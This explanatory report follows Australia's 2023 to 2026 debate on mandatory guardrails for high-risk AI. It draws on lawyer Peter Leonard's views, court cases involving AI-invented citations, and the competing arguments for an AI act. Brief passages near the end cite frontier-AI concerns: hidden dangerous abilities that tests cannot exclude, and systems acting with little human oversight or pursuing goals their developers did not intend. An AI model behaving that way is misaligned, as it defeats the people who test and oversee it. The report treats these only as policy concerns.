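# Peter Leonard on Australia's proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI

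## Who is Peter Leonard, and what did the Australian government propose?

Peter Leonard is an Australian technology lawyer and business consultant who took part in the Safe and Responsible AI process, the federal consultation on AI regulation that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources began in June 2023. The government published a discussion paper that month, an interim response in January 2024 and a proposals paper in September 2024. In the proposals paper, it proposed ten mandatory guardrails, which would be legal duties for organisations that build or use AI in ways that could seriously harm people or society. Leonard made his own submission in 2023 and led the expert panel that prepared the Australian Computer Society's submission. Much of the debate was about whether Australia should amend its existing laws or pass a standalone AI act, a single new statute regulating AI across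 the economy. In December 2025 the government decided against such an act.

### Leonard's career and interests

Leonard was a founding partner of the law firm Gilbert + Tobin and led its technology and data practice for 28 years until he retired from the firm in 2017, according to *Peter Leonard*, Terrapinn's conference speaker profile of him. During that time the firm grew from four partners to more than eighty, and he still consults for it, according to his biography from UNSW (the University of New South Wales).

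Leonard's own consultancy, Data Synergies, advises organisations on AI governance, meaning the rules, roles, training and checks by which an organisation controls its own use of AI. Many of his clients were data analytics providers, large companies and government agencies, according to the Law Society of New South Wales' *About our presenter* (2019). By then he was also a part-time Professor of Practice at UNSW Business School, a post he still held in 2024. He moved to an adjunct professorship in the university's law faculty in January 2025, according to *Peter Leonard*, his entry in the online staff directory The Org.

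Leonard also chaired the Australian Computer Society's committee on AI and ethics in 2019, and by 2024 UNSW listed him as the committee's immediate past chair. The Australian Cyber Conference's *Peter Leonard* (2024) lists him as a member of the New South Wales Government's AI Review Committee, which examines state agencies' proposed uses of AI.

Leonard has advised governments on AI while earning part of his living from businesses that mandatory guardrails would bind. He also chairs the regulatory and advocacy working group of a marketing industry association, according to ADMA's *Peter Leonard*. His interest could lead him to support or oppose new duties, which would cost his clients money but also bring work to a consultant who helps companies comply. That is a reason to check his arguments against the government's own documents, though it doesn't reliably predict what he will argue.

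### The discussion paper and the interim response

The government released the discussion paper on 1 June 2023. In *Safe and responsible AI*, his announcement as minister for industry and science, Ed Husic said Australia should consider whether its existing safeguards were "fit for purpose". He released a scientific report on generative AI the same day. Generative AI means models that produce text, images or other content, and the applications built on those models.

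The discussion paper put 20 questions to the public, which the law firm Cornwalls reprinted in *Mind the Gap* (2023), and contained no draft rules. The department asked which risks existing law failed to cover, whether any uses of AI should be banned outright, and whether public agencies and private firms should face different rules. It also asked when generic solutions work better than technology-specific ones. That question bears on technology-neutral laws, such as consumer and discrimination law, which regulate conduct or harm whatever tool a person uses. The final question was whether a risk-based approach should be voluntary or mandatory, and whether it should apply to developers (those who build AI), deployers (those who put it to use) or both.

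A risk-based approach sets stricter rules for more dangerous uses, and in 2023 the department attached a draft scale of risk. Mondaq's *Calculated risk* summarised low risk as effects that were limited, reversible or brief. High risk meant effects that were "systemic, irreversible or perpetual", and the two examples were surgical robots and self-driving cars.

The consultation closed on 4 August 2023. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources received 510 submissions and published 448 of them, according to its *Published responses* page. About a fifth came from individuals, the largest single group. Another 345 people attended virtual town halls and more than 200 joined roundtables, according to the department's *Australian Government's interim response to safe and responsible AI consultation*.

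The government replied on 17 January 2024 with its *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response*. It concluded that existing laws did not adequately prevent harms from AI before they occurred, and that some of those harms would be difficult or impossible to reverse. Submitters broadly agreed that voluntary promises from companies were not enough, but industry groups preferred to strengthen existing laws, while consumer groups and academics were more likely to want new ones. Submitters also named at least ten existing legal frameworks that might need updating or clarifying for AI.

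The government decided to consider mandatory guardrails for organisations that develop or deploy AI in "legitimate, high-risk settings" and to leave low-risk uses largely alone. It had not settled whether guardrails were warranted, since it promised to consult on "the case for and the form of" them. It committed to three immediate steps: a voluntary safety standard, talks with industry about labelling AI-generated material, and a temporary group of expert advisers. It put off defining "high-risk" after hearing widely differing views on the term.

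### The test for high-risk AI

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources published the definition on 5 September 2024 in its proposals paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024). The public had four weeks to respond, until 4 October, according to Scimex's *Expert Reaction* (2024). The department received more than 300 submissions in this second round of consultation, according to its *Published responses* page.

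The department divided high-risk AI into two categories. One covers systems whose uses an organisation knows or can foresee. To decide whether such a use is high-risk, the organisation would have to consider six principles:

- (a) Human rights. The risk of unjustified harm to a person's rights under Australian human rights law or Australia's international obligations. Australia has no single federal charter of rights, so the department drew on international covenants as well.
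- (b) Health and safety, physical or mental. One example was an AI-driven pulse oximeter that overestimated blood oxygen in patients with darker skin, who then received too little treatment.
- (c) Legal effects on a person, defamation, or effects of similar weight. Loss of access to housing, finance or an essential service would count.
- (d) Harm to groups of people or to the collective rights of cultural groups, including First Nations people.
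- (e) Harm to the economy, society, the environment or the rule of law. The department had in mind election disinformation, large-scale scams using cloned voices, and poorly designed systems for automating environmental approvals.
- (f) The severity and extent of the harms in (a) to (e): who would suffer them, how many people, how likely the harm is, and how well any safeguards work.

Unlike the other principles, (f) has to exclude minor cases, based on severity and extent, because almost any software that handles personal information carries some risk to somebody's rights. The technology industry's association, AIIA (2024), objected that the department had not said whether a use became high-risk by meeting one principle, several or all of them. If one was enough, the association argued, (a) and (e) were so broad that they could cover low-risk uses. It wanted a much higher threshold, based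 on imminent harm.

The objection has force, because the Department of Industry, Science and Resources wrote that organisations should consider the principles "as a whole", which rules out a mechanical count but sets no threshold. Its worked examples are more helpful. A service that scans CVs and determines whether a person is suitable for a job would be high-risk, because it affects access to work and could discriminate. A rostering system could be high-risk too, for instance if it ignored an employee's caring duties. A tool that fills in payroll forms from attendance data probably would not be, nor would unlocking a phone by face. These answers are sensible, but a company whose product falls between the CV scanner and the payroll tool would still have to make its own judgement. The department asked whether a list of specific uses, like those in the European Union's AI Act and Canada's draft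 law, would give more certainty. It also warned that a list can capture harmless uses within a listed field.

The other category is general-purpose AI, which means models that people can use or adapt for a variety of purposes. The department's example of an AI model is GPT-4, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Nobody can foresee every use of a general-purpose model, so a test based on intended use will miss some of the danger. The government therefore proposed to apply the guardrails to all such models, regardless of how a particular customer used them.

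The paper is inconsistent about which general-purpose models it would cover. In one passage the department limited the category to "advanced, highly-capable" models, and in another it proposed to cover every general-purpose model, which under the paper's broad definition would include small and weak ones. It asked for views on which approach to take, and on whether to set the threshold by expert advice or by the amount of computation involved, possibly at 10^25 or 10^26 operations. The European Union had already adopted tiered rules, with basic duties for all general-purpose models and further duties for those that pose "systemic risk". Canada's draft law covered them all. Most of the highly capable models came from overseas, so the government had a practical reason to stay close to foreign rules.

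### The ten guardrails

The proposals paper defines a developer as anyone who designs, builds, trains, adapts or combines AI models and applications. A deployer is anyone who supplies or uses an AI system to provide a product or service, including inside their own organisation. One company can be both. A business that customises a bought-in model might become its developer by "adapting" it, and the department asked how much adaptation should be enough. End users would have no duties under the guardrails.

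The department wanted to assign each duty to whoever could best control the risk. A developer that runs its model remotely and sells access keeps most of the control, but a deployer that downloads an open model can change it. The table shows the proposed division of duties.

| What the guardrails concern | Guardrail | Developer's part | Deployer's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the organisation | 1. Publish an accountability process | Set out policies, responsibilities, staff training and a plan for complying with the law | Say who oversees the system once it is in use |
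| | 2. Manage risks | Identify and reduce risks, including those built into a general-purpose model | Follow the developer's instructions, manage the risks of the particular use and watch for new ones |
| Building and controlling the system | 3. Protect the system and govern its data | Check the quality and origin of training and test data, and store it securely | Do the same for any data added later |
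| | 4. Test and monitor | Test against measures suited to the purpose, then refine the system after release | Monitor the system in operation |
| | 5. Keep humans in control | Build in ways for people to understand the system and intervene | Train the people who oversee it |
| Treating people fairly | 6. Tell people about AI | Make it possible to label AI-generated content | Tell people when AI makes decisions about them or is talking to them, and label its output |
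| | 7. Let people challenge outcomes | None listed | Set up a process for complaints |
| Showing the work to others | 8. Share information along the supply chain | Explain the system's abilities, limits and risks | Report incidents and new risks to the developer |
| | 9. Keep records | Document design, data, training and testing | Document deployment and use |
| | 10. Assess compliance | Complete an assessment before deployment | Possibly repeat it after retraining or major changes |

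Several of these guardrails require more than their titles suggest. Guardrail 3 would require organisations to obtain their data legally and disclose its sources. Guardrail 4 would require developers of general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing, in which testers try to draw out dangerous abilities. Guardrail 9, in a provision aimed at the largest AI companies, would require anyone training a state-of-the-art general-purpose model with potentially dangerous emergent abilities to disclose the training run to the Australian government.

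The proposal adjusted other duties to what was practical. The department accepted that a person cannot always supervise a fast automated system in real time, so guardrail 5 allowed a developer to design the system to let someone review and reverse its decisions instead. Methods for marking AI-generated content were still immature, and guardrail 6 required only "best efforts" to make it detectable.

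The department allowed for developers themselves, outside assessors, or government bodies and regulators to carry out the assessments under guardrail 10, and acknowledged that qualified assessors might be scarce at first. A developer's assessment of its own work is a weaker check than an independent one, but either could lead to a certificate that the company may show the public. Guardrail 7 also leaves a gap, because a person harmed by a flaw in the underlying model would complain to the business that used it, and would have to rely on that business to report the problem to the developer under guardrail 8.

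### The voluntary standard and the question of force

The government issued the Voluntary AI Safety Standard on the same day as the proposals paper. The standard mostly mirrors the proposed mandatory guardrails, as Conventus Law (2024) observed, but it is guidance for every Australian organisation that uses AI, at any level of risk, and imposes no legal duty. The guardrails would have been legally binding, but only on developers and deployers of high-risk AI, including general-purpose models. The government encouraged businesses to adopt the standard early as preparation, and in its announcement, carried by Scimex, it referred to certainty "ahead of implementing mandatory guardrails". That wording was more definite than the proposals paper, in which the government was still considering its options.

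The largest choice still open was how to make the guardrails binding. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources offered three options without recommending one: amending existing laws one by one, passing framework legislation that those laws would then apply, or passing a standalone AI act. Enforcement and liability depended on this choice, so a company reading the ten proposed guardrails in September 2024 could not know which regulator would enforce them or what penalty it would face for a breach.

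## What did Leonard tell the government in 2023?

Leonard titled his own submission on the discussion paper "Safe and responsible AI in Australia after generative AI". The panel he led wrote the Australian Computer Society (ACS) response, so it represents the society's position, which may differ from his. Neither text was available, so the best source for his own argument is an article he later wrote for BusinessThink, a UNSW Business School publication.

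In *GenAI before the courts*, Leonard wrote that his submission dealt at length with the risks of generative AI and ways to assess and reduce them. The article covers events up to 12 December 2023, four months after the consultation closed, so some of his examples came too late for the submission. He mainly argues that organisations had learned to assess older kinds of AI but not generative AI, and that new laws alone would not fix that.

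### Why older checks did not fit generative AI

Most of the AI that law firms used before ChatGPT had a single purpose. The vendor and the firm tested it for that purpose, and specially trained staff operated it. Governments had also developed ways to assess such systems. Leonard, who sat on New South Wales's AI Review Committee, gave the example of the state government's AI Assessment Framework. He called it excellent, and other Australian governments were adopting it, but he said its designers had not written it for large language models, the models behind tools such as ChatGPT.

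Leonard gave four reasons why those models were harder to govern. One was that they make errors that nobody can predict, and their wrong answers read as well as their right ones. He thought the benefits were large enough to justify using the technology widely, but that this made excessive reliance on it very likely. Organisations that relied on unchecked output could face claims under existing law, such as claims for misleading conduct or breach of copyright.

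Another reason was that users may disclose confidential information when they type a request. Leonard had already described how this could happen in a hospital, in a podcast reported in UNSW BusinessThink's *Protecting your privacy*. ChatGPT could turn a doctor's notes into a good first draft of a discharge summary, and a careful doctor would catch any mistakes in it, but the doctor would already have sent the patient's record to an outside company. Leonard expected this risk to decline as organisations set up their own controlled systems and people learned to use privacy settings.

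He also argued that generative AI escapes oversight because it is easy to use, comparing it to a Swiss army knife that anyone can pick up for any task. This is probably the best explanation of why the older frameworks fell short, since a formal assessment can catch a system that an agency plans to buy but will miss a chatbot that an employee opens in a browser.

Leonard's remaining reason was the difference between open and closed models. He used "open" to mean public tools that anyone can prompt, and "closed" to mean systems that an organisation confines, evaluates and refines with its own data. In the proposals paper, an open model is instead one that a business can download and change. Leonard expected many businesses and agencies to adopt closed systems within 12 months, which would address some of the risks. A closed system keeps information inside the organisation but can still invent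 facts, so this change would help more with confidentiality than with convincing errors.

### Two uses of ChatGPT in court

Leonard illustrated good and bad governance with two court cases. In England, Lord Justice Birss of the Court of Appeal used ChatGPT to write part of a judgment and called it "jolly useful". He asked it to summarise the relevant law, a narrow task in a field he knew well. He recognised the answer as acceptable and put it into his draft, for which he took full personal responsibility.

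In New York, Steven Schwartz, a lawyer with more than 30 years' experience, represented Roberto Mata, who was suing the airline Avianca over an injury from a serving cart. Schwartz filed a brief that cited at least six court decisions invented by ChatGPT, and he stood by them after the court questioned them. In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel ordered Schwartz and his firm to pay $5,000. The judge saw "nothing inherently improper" in using a reliable AI tool, but penalised the lawyers for failing in their existing duty to ensure their filings were accurate.

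Birss and Schwartz were both experienced and used the same product, but Birss asked about law he already knew and checked the answer, while Schwartz filed cases he had not verified. The comparison supports Leonard's view that the surrounding checks matter more than the tool. It also shows how demanding those checks are, since Birss had to be an expert to judge the summary at a glance. Someone who uses a chatbot because they don't have a lawyer can't do that and has to look up every case.

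Leonard suggested that *Mata* might reveal "a transitional problem, and not a lacuna in regulation". He argued that lawyers already had a duty to check their work, and that the embarrassment of worldwide press coverage would deter most of them from repeating the mistake, whether or not a parliament banned it. He called this "one view" and qualified it by noting that non-lawyers also rely on generative AI, often outside the courts. For instance, a group of Australian accounting academics had made false allegations against the big four consultancy firms in a submission to a parliamentary inquiry. One of the academics had started using Google's Bard chatbot that week and had taken case studies from it.

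### What law can and cannot do

Leonard concluded that changes to the law may give organisations better incentives to be careful, but that many would still "get it wrong". He advised law firms not to ban generative AI but to set up rules and reviews for its use, restrict what staff enter into public tools, train people, and have skilled lawyers check the output. A firm could start on these AI governance measures without waiting for a new statute.

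He had explained the reasoning more fully in 2021, in an interview for UNSW BusinessThink's *How to avoid the ethical pitfalls of artificial intelligence and machine learning*. He said some regulation was needed to create the right incentives, but organisations must know how to achieve good outcomes before the law punishes them for bad ones. A penalty can make a company want to avoid harm, but the company still has to learn how to test a system and when to distrust one. Leonard therefore wanted practical tools first, followed by "a big stick" for organisations that failed to use them properly.

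Leonard's main example was Robodebt, the federal scheme that used an algorithm to recover supposed overpayments of social security and wrongly pursued many legitimate recipients. He said the scheme was clearly illegal, because the law required officials to consider the facts of each case. That law was already in place and did not prevent the harm. Leonard thought the algorithm was part of the problem, but the larger part was that officials did not understand its limits and relied on it where it was wrong.

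The same interview also contains evidence for stronger law. Leonard complained that the federal government had published ethical principles for AI more than 18 months earlier without saying what would happen to anyone who ignored them. He considered small, fast-growing companies especially dangerous, and observed that they lacked checks partly because nobody required them to have any. If that is right, many companies will not learn good governance until the law requires it, and waiting for them to learn it first could take a long time. Law can also require governance directly, as the first two guardrails proposed in 2024 would have done.

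### Did the failures decline?

Leonard expected failures to decline as generative AI made fewer errors and people grew used to it. The best evidence on this, at least for the courts, is *GenAI, Fake Law & Fallout* (2025), a review of 520 cases from 1 January 2023 to 30 September 2025 by the UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession. It covers official records from ten countries and territories with legal systems based wholly or partly on common law, including Australia, the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. It includes cases where the record noted that somebody had used generative AI, or was suspected of using it, to prepare material for the proceedings, and excludes cases known only from press reports.

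The number of cases rose from roughly two a month in 2023 to roughly 44 a month in the first nine months of 2025. About 5% of the decisions came from 2023, 19% from 2024 and 76% from those nine months of 2025. Australia had 87 cases, more than any country except the United States, which had 319.

| Who used the AI | All ten jurisdictions | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| People representing themselves | 351 (67.5%) | 68 (78.2%) |
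| Lawyers | 139 (26.7%) | 10 (11.5%) |
| Judges, expert witnesses and others | 30 (5.8%) | 9 (10.3%) |
| Total | 520 | 87 |

These figures do not give a failure rate, because nobody has counted how many court documents people prepared with AI. If people prepared thirty times as many in 2025 as in 2023, the failure rate fell even though the monthly count of bad filings rose about twentyfold. Leonard could then be right that each use had become safer, but courts and opposing parties still had more bad filings to deal with.

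The count is also incomplete. The UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession called its collection the "tip of the iceberg", because parties often correct mistakes before a judgment and many Australian courts publish only selected decisions. American court files are much easier to search, which inflates the United States' share. Some of the increase may come from judges mentioning AI more often now that courts have issued guidance on it. UNSW's announcement of the review (2025) makes a smaller error in the other direction by calling all 520 cases misuse, although the researchers' definition also covers uses that did no harm.

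The evidence is clearer on whether the publicity about *Mata* would stop other lawyers from making the same mistake. It did not. Several of the Australian cases closely resemble it:

- In *Valu*, decided in January 2025, a solicitor filed citations and quotations that ChatGPT had invented. He blamed ill health and lack of time.
- In *JNE24*, decided in August 2025, a lawyer used Anthropic's Claude for research and then asked Microsoft's Copilot to validate the result. Some of the cases he cited did not exist. The judge ordered him to pay $8,371.30 in costs and referred him to the regulator.
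- In *Dayal*, decided in August 2024, the false cases came from an AI research tool built into a legal software package. The regulator later barred the solicitor from running his own practice and required two years of supervised work.

Leonard distinguished between specialist and general tools, and had pointed out that a specialist legal AI called Lawrence scored 74% on the English solicitors' exam, against a recent pass mark of 53%. *Dayal* complicates that distinction, because a product sold to lawyers can evidently still invent cases, and its professional packaging may make users less suspicious. The problem continued into 2026. In August, *Blame the chatbot* (Neilson, 2026) described the courts' criticisms as a familiar refrain that judges repeated each time they caught another lawyer.

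Part of the explanation may be that knowing about the danger is not enough. In *The Promise and the Peril of the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Legg, McNamara and Alimardani attribute misuse partly to automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's answer too readily, and to "verification drift", in which users start cautiously and gradually stop checking. Leonard had hoped that familiarity would make people more careful, but it may also make them complacent.

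The same cases support his argument about governance. In *Murray*, a native title claim in the Federal Court, a junior solicitor working remotely compiled citations with Google Scholar and did not verify them. The supervising solicitor admitted that the firm had no adequate system for checking the work. Courts dealt with all these lawyers under existing professional duties, without an AI statute. A new prohibition would have added little to those duties, but having a second person check the citations would probably have prevented the errors.

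This kind of governance cannot help most of the people in the review, because they represented themselves. They had no firm, supervisor or training, and professional conduct rules did not apply to them, although they still had a duty not to mislead the court. Leonard had anticipated this problem, citing an Englishwoman who gave a tax tribunal nine cases invented by ChatGPT and did not know she could check them in a free database. He praised New Zealand's courts for issuing separate guidance for judges, lawyers and non-lawyers in December 2023.

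Guidance only works if people find it and act on it. Queensland's courts published guidelines for non-lawyers in May 2024. Ten months later, a Queensland tribunal concluded that a woman who had cited non-existent cases was unaware of the guidelines. In a Fair Work Commission case, a man got advice from ChatGPT to consult a lawyer or a union but brought a hopeless claim without doing so.

More accurate models would not solve everything. The researchers found that people also used AI to produce long, irrelevant documents, which courts and opponents had to read. In *May v Costaras* (2025), a woman representing herself openly used AI to prepare her case in the New South Wales Court of Appeal. She cited at least one invented authority, but most of the others were real cases with little bearing on the dispute. A tool that never invents a case could still worsen this problem by making it easier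 to write long documents.

### Two other answers to the same questions

Leonard focused mainly on how organisations use AI. Two other submissions, both dated 26 July 2023, dealt more directly with what the law should regulate. One came from his own university. The UNSW Allens Hub, a research group run jointly with the law firm Allens, wrote it with a business school research group funded mainly by the school and Google. Five academics signed it: Lyria Bennett Moses, Katharine Kemp, Annabelle Lee, Kayleen Manwaring and Rob Nicholls. Leonard's name does not appear, so its argument should not be attributed to him.

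UNSW Allens Hub's *Supporting Responsible AI* (2023) argued that a law should define and regulate a technology only when the problem is specific to that technology. It gave the example of human cloning, where Australia banned particular techniques for producing clones because a ban on genetically identical people would have outlawed identical twins. The harms that people associate with AI rarely fit a technical definition as well. Robodebt caused mass errors with conventional programming, people can spread misinformation without AI, and an organisation can discriminate using ordinary statistics or stereotypes. A law limited to "AI systems" would miss all of these and would soon be out of date.

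This was not an argument for leaving the law alone. The UNSW Allens Hub identified gaps in four areas and proposed changes in each:

- Consumer law prohibits misleading conduct but not every manipulative website design. An app can exploit a customer's weaknesses without telling a lie.
- Discrimination law lets an organisation defend a biased system as "reasonable" if it is generally useful. It also encourages organisations to delete data on race or sex, which makes it harder to test whether a system treats groups differently.
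- Eighteen federal Acts and regulations allow computers to make official decisions. Some ask only whether the computer is "functioning correctly", which makes little sense for a system designed to be right most of the time.
- Privacy law exempted small businesses and gave individuals no direct right to sue.

The academics accepted AI-specific rules where the technology itself was the problem, as with autonomous weapons and mass biometric identification. They distrusted industry self-regulation and preferred mandatory codes designed jointly with regulators. Their position is compatible with Leonard's, but it gives the law a larger role. He treated law mostly as an incentive for good governance, while they identified harms that existing law would allow even if an organisation governed its AI carefully. For example, a company could check every output of a manipulative shopping app and find that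 it was working as intended.

The Gradient Institute, a nonprofit that researches and audits AI systems, made the strongest case for AI-specific law. Its submission to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources separated the risks of using AI in a particular setting from the risks of developing it. On the risks of use, the institute largely agreed with the Allens Hub. It criticised the discussion paper's scale of low, medium and high risk because a system can be likely to discriminate but unlikely to spread misinformation, so standard controls for "high risk" might not address the actual danger. It preferred to apply existing laws and update them where necessary.

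The Gradient Institute saw development differently because frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, might have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Developers improve these models largely by training them with more computing power, and new abilities emerge that nobody designed or predicted. Tests can reveal a dangerous ability but can't prove that a model has none, and somebody may find a prompt that brings one out once the model is in wide use. The institute therefore wanted rules that apply during development, as Australia already has for medicines, nuclear technology and genetically modified organisms. Developers would have to show that a model was safe before releasing it. Because the harm could cross borders, the institute also wanted Australia to lead work on international standards.

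If no test can rule out a hidden ability, no developer can prove that a model poses no danger, so a strict reading of the rule would block every frontier model. The institute said it did not want a general ban, so regulators would have to decide how much evidence is enough, as they do when approving medicines. The institute left that threshold to future standards.

Leonard's remedies do not address this risk. A law firm can check citations and a hospital can keep patient records out of a public chatbot, but neither can remove a dangerous ability from a model that another company built. A criminal who wants to use that ability will not adopt a governance framework. The Allens Hub's proposals are similarly limited, since amended consumer and privacy laws would mostly apply after a developer had released the model.

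## Should Australia amend existing laws or pass an AI act?

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources wrote in its proposals paper that many existing Australian laws put duties only on businesses that use AI, not on the companies that develop it. The department's three options for making the guardrails binding differ largely in how far they would extend duties to developers.

### One recruitment tool under three kinds of law

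Suppose an employer buys software that scores job applications and rejects the lowest-scoring ones. The vendor is the developer and the employer is the deployer. The tool resembles the department's CV scanner, so it would almost certainly count as high-risk AI.

Under the guardrails, the vendor would have to use representative training data, test whether the tool treats some groups unfairly, explain its limits to the employer and complete an assessment before selling it. The employer would have to train the people who oversee the tool, monitor its results, tell applicants about it and give them a way to complain. The option Australia chooses would determine whether both companies have these duties and who they would answer to.

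One option was to amend existing laws one at a time, with each agency reviewing its own statutes and adding any missing guardrails. Businesses and regulators already know these laws, and the government could learn as it went. But some regulators might lack the money or expertise to act, and others might define high-risk AI differently. The department expected "regulatory siloes", with a heavier burden on companies that work in several sectors.

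With framework legislation, Parliament would write the definitions and guardrails once, in a statute that has no effect until other laws refer to it. Australia already has a law of this kind, the Regulatory Powers (Standard Provisions) Act 2014, which contains standard investigation and enforcement powers for use under other Acts. A framework law for AI would make the definitions consistent, but regulators would still have only the powers and penalties in the laws they administer. The Australian Human Rights Commission, for example, handles discrimination complaints but cannot itself fine an employer.

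A standalone AI act would impose the guardrails directly. The government would create an AI regulator or expand the powers of an existing one, which would take time and money. To avoid duplication, the department suggested exempting sectors whose own rules were at least as strict. Canada's draft law did this for medical devices.

The table applies these general descriptions to the recruitment tool.

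| Option | Vendor's duties | Employer's duties | Who enforces them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amend existing laws | Few or none, unless an amended law already covers software developers | Guardrails added separately to discrimination, workplace and privacy law | The existing regulator for each law |
| Framework legislation | The same limit applies | One common set of guardrails, once those laws adopt it | The existing regulators, with their existing penalties |
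| Standalone AI act | All the developer's guardrails, including an assessment before sale | All the deployer's guardrails | An AI regulator, while other regulators continue to enforce their own laws |

The vendor's position matters because the employer cannot see how the tool works. If the tool learned from past hiring decisions that favoured men, the employer would see only a list of scores. A bank could require test results in its contract, but a small business buying a monthly subscription probably could not. The department acknowledged that amending existing laws could add duties that apply before release only where those laws already allow them, as they do for medicines. Covering the whole economy might also require parts of the other two options.

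### What Leonard has said since 2023

Leonard has made no known public statement on the interim response, the proposals paper, the National AI Plan of December 2025 or the announcement of November 2026. Parliament of Australia's *Appendix 1*, the list of submitters to a Senate committee's 2024 inquiry into AI, includes the Australian Computer Society but not Leonard. He has spoken on related subjects, including consumer profiling in 2024 and automated decision-making on 29 May 2025, according to his IAPP speaker profile.

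Leonard came closest to the question in an interview in ADMA's *Regulatory Spotlight*, undated but probably from 2025. He said regulators used to focus on what companies said about their use of consumer data, and now examined the controls that ensure companies do what they say. He listed regulators of privacy, online safety, competition and consumer protection, among others, and called the change "sensible and overdue". He also predicted that AI regulation would expand, as part of a forecast about how complicated marketers' work would become, but he did not call for an AI act.

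The regulators Leonard described already demand proof of good governance, which suggests that much can be done without a new statute. He also said that there are so many regulators that nobody could understand all the rules alone, and that regulators and marketers "need to get out more and talk to each other". A standalone act would not solve this, since it would probably add a regulator without removing any.

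Leonard's earlier emphasis on internal checks and existing duties also suggests that he would favour starting with existing laws. In the recruitment example, he would probably ask first whether the employer had tested the tool and trained its staff. But he would not necessarily oppose binding guardrails, given his 2021 complaint that ethical principles were not enforced. His arguments do not establish whether the vendor should be accountable to an AI regulator.

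### The case for existing law first

The Productivity Commission, the federal government's independent economic adviser, made the most detailed case against a standalone act. In September 2024 the commission's *The best way to regulate AI might be not to specifically regulate AI* argued that existing rules already covered most uses of AI. It was written by a competition specialist who had helped draft the commission's submission to the Senate inquiry. The commission developed the argument in its final report of 10 December 2025, *Harnessing data and digital technology*, where it called AI-specific regulation a "last resort".

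It wanted each regulator to start with a gap analysis. The regulator would ask how people use AI in its field, whether AI makes serious harm more likely, and whether existing law covers the extra risk. If existing law fell short, the government should improve enforcement or amend the law, and then consider new technology-neutral law. It should write rules specifically for AI only if none of this would work.

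Its main reason, which the UNSW Allens Hub had also given in 2023, was that a law limited to AI misses the same harm done by other means. A ban on using AI to discriminate against job applicants would not cover a manager who discriminated on instinct, and it might discourage employers from adopting software even where it was no worse than the manager. The commission's model was a 2024 amendment to the Criminal Code that made it a crime to share sexual images of people without their consent, whether the images are real photographs or AI-generated fakes.

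The commission also worried about the economic cost of regulation. It expected AI to raise labour productivity by about 4.3% over the next decade, though it admitted considerable uncertainty, and it feared that unclear rules would delay investment. Its Australian evidence for such a delay came largely from businesses. The technology industry's association reported a "wait-and-see" effect, and the accounting software company MYOB wanted clarity about the status and timing of the guardrails. Montu, a healthcare company, feared excessive regulation but added that a lack of clear regulation "creates risks of its own". Either passing or rejecting an act would have given these businesses some clarity, so their complaints support a quick decision more than a decision against the guardrails.

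The Productivity Commission considered the guardrails sensible as voluntary guidance but had three objections to making them mandatory:

- The proposal ignored the role of existing law. This is overstated, because amending existing laws was one of the department's options, and its version of a standalone act included exemptions for sectors with equivalent rules.
- It could treat common tools such as ChatGPT as high-risk regardless of their use. This is a fair criticism, since the department had not decided which general-purpose models to cover.
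- It regulated processes such as testing and record-keeping, which do not directly prevent harm and which some sectors already require.

The most important objection is to regulating processes, because a vendor could complete every document and still sell a biased tool. But a law that covers only outcomes applies after applicants have been turned down for the job, and they may never learn why. Testing before sale is one of the few ways to find the bias earlier. The commission accepted similar reasoning for cars. They must meet Australian design rules before anyone can import them, because the government judged that technology-neutral law would not do enough about defects.

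### The case for an economy-wide act

The Senate committee reached the opposite conclusion in November 2024 and called for "new whole-of-economy, dedicated legislation to regulate high-risk uses of AI", as reported in iTnews' *Gov should regulate 'high-risk' uses of AI, inquiry finds*. It wanted the law to include a non-exhaustive list of high-risk uses. This would reduce uncertainty about the high-risk test, because a vendor could check whether the list included recruitment tools. Coalition members McGrath and Reynolds disagreed with parts of the report. In their *Dissenting report*, they wanted AI policy to protect security, intellectual property and democratic institutions without limiting the technology's opportunities.

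The ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society argued to the Productivity Commission that AI systems and their supply chains are so complex and opaque that existing laws are "extremely difficult" to apply to them. On that view, an AI act would make existing laws easier to apply. In the recruitment example, a rejected applicant might need the vendor's test results to prove discrimination, and the guardrails would at least ensure that the vendor had tested the tool and kept records.

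The commission agreed that AI can make it harder to establish who is liable, but replied that the guardrails were too rigid because they would be unnecessary in some cases and insufficient in others. It said only gap analyses could show where they were needed.

The Human Technology Institute, based at the University of Technology Sydney, suggested that the government do a quick gap analysis while it worked on the guardrails. The commission objected that the government would then design the guardrails without knowing where the gaps were. This objection is less convincing, because legislation takes long enough to prepare that the early findings could shape it. Waiting for the reviews could also mean a long delay, since the commission wanted them done urgently but set no deadline. The completed reviews it listed came from the Treasury, the health department and the medicines regulator, none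 of which is responsible for discrimination in hiring.

International consistency was another argument for an act, since the department had pointed to the European Union and Canada as models. This argument was weaker by December 2025. Canada's bill had lapsed before the country's 2025 election. The commission reviewed the 38 members of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, and found that jurisdictions with broad AI laws produced about 35% of the group's GDP, while those that had passed no AI-specific law produced 49%. An Australian company selling to Europe would still benefit from matching European rules, but Australia had no common international standard to adopt.

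### From the National AI Plan to a safety regulator

On 2 December 2025, the government released its National AI Plan, in which it chose to rely on existing law and confirmed that it would not introduce the mandatory guardrails. The legal scholars Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025) called this "a major reversal" in *Australia's national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?* The Productivity Commission welcomed the decision in its final report eight days later, though it had already recommended gap analyses in its interim report.

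Under the plan, the government set up an AI Safety Institute to test new systems, share information about risks and advise regulators, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*. The institute could help a regulator understand a recruitment tool, but existing regulators remained responsible for enforcement. The Australian Government likewise said in its response to the Senate committee that it would continue to build on existing law.

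The government became more active in July 2026, when the assistant minister for technology, Andrew Charlton, divided AI risk into two tiers, as the law firm Maddocks reported. The first covers everyday harms, including those from automated decisions, and the second covers frontier risks, such as systems that act with little human oversight or pursue goals their developers didn't intend.

Australian Government ministers also listed safety priorities for everyday harms that month. Fraser (2026) summarised them as a digital duty of care, consultation on further privacy reform, safety at work, consumer risks such as surveillance pricing, and a framework for automated decisions by government. Some of these could eventually affect hiring software, though the government framework would not cover private employers. The list did not revive the guardrails.

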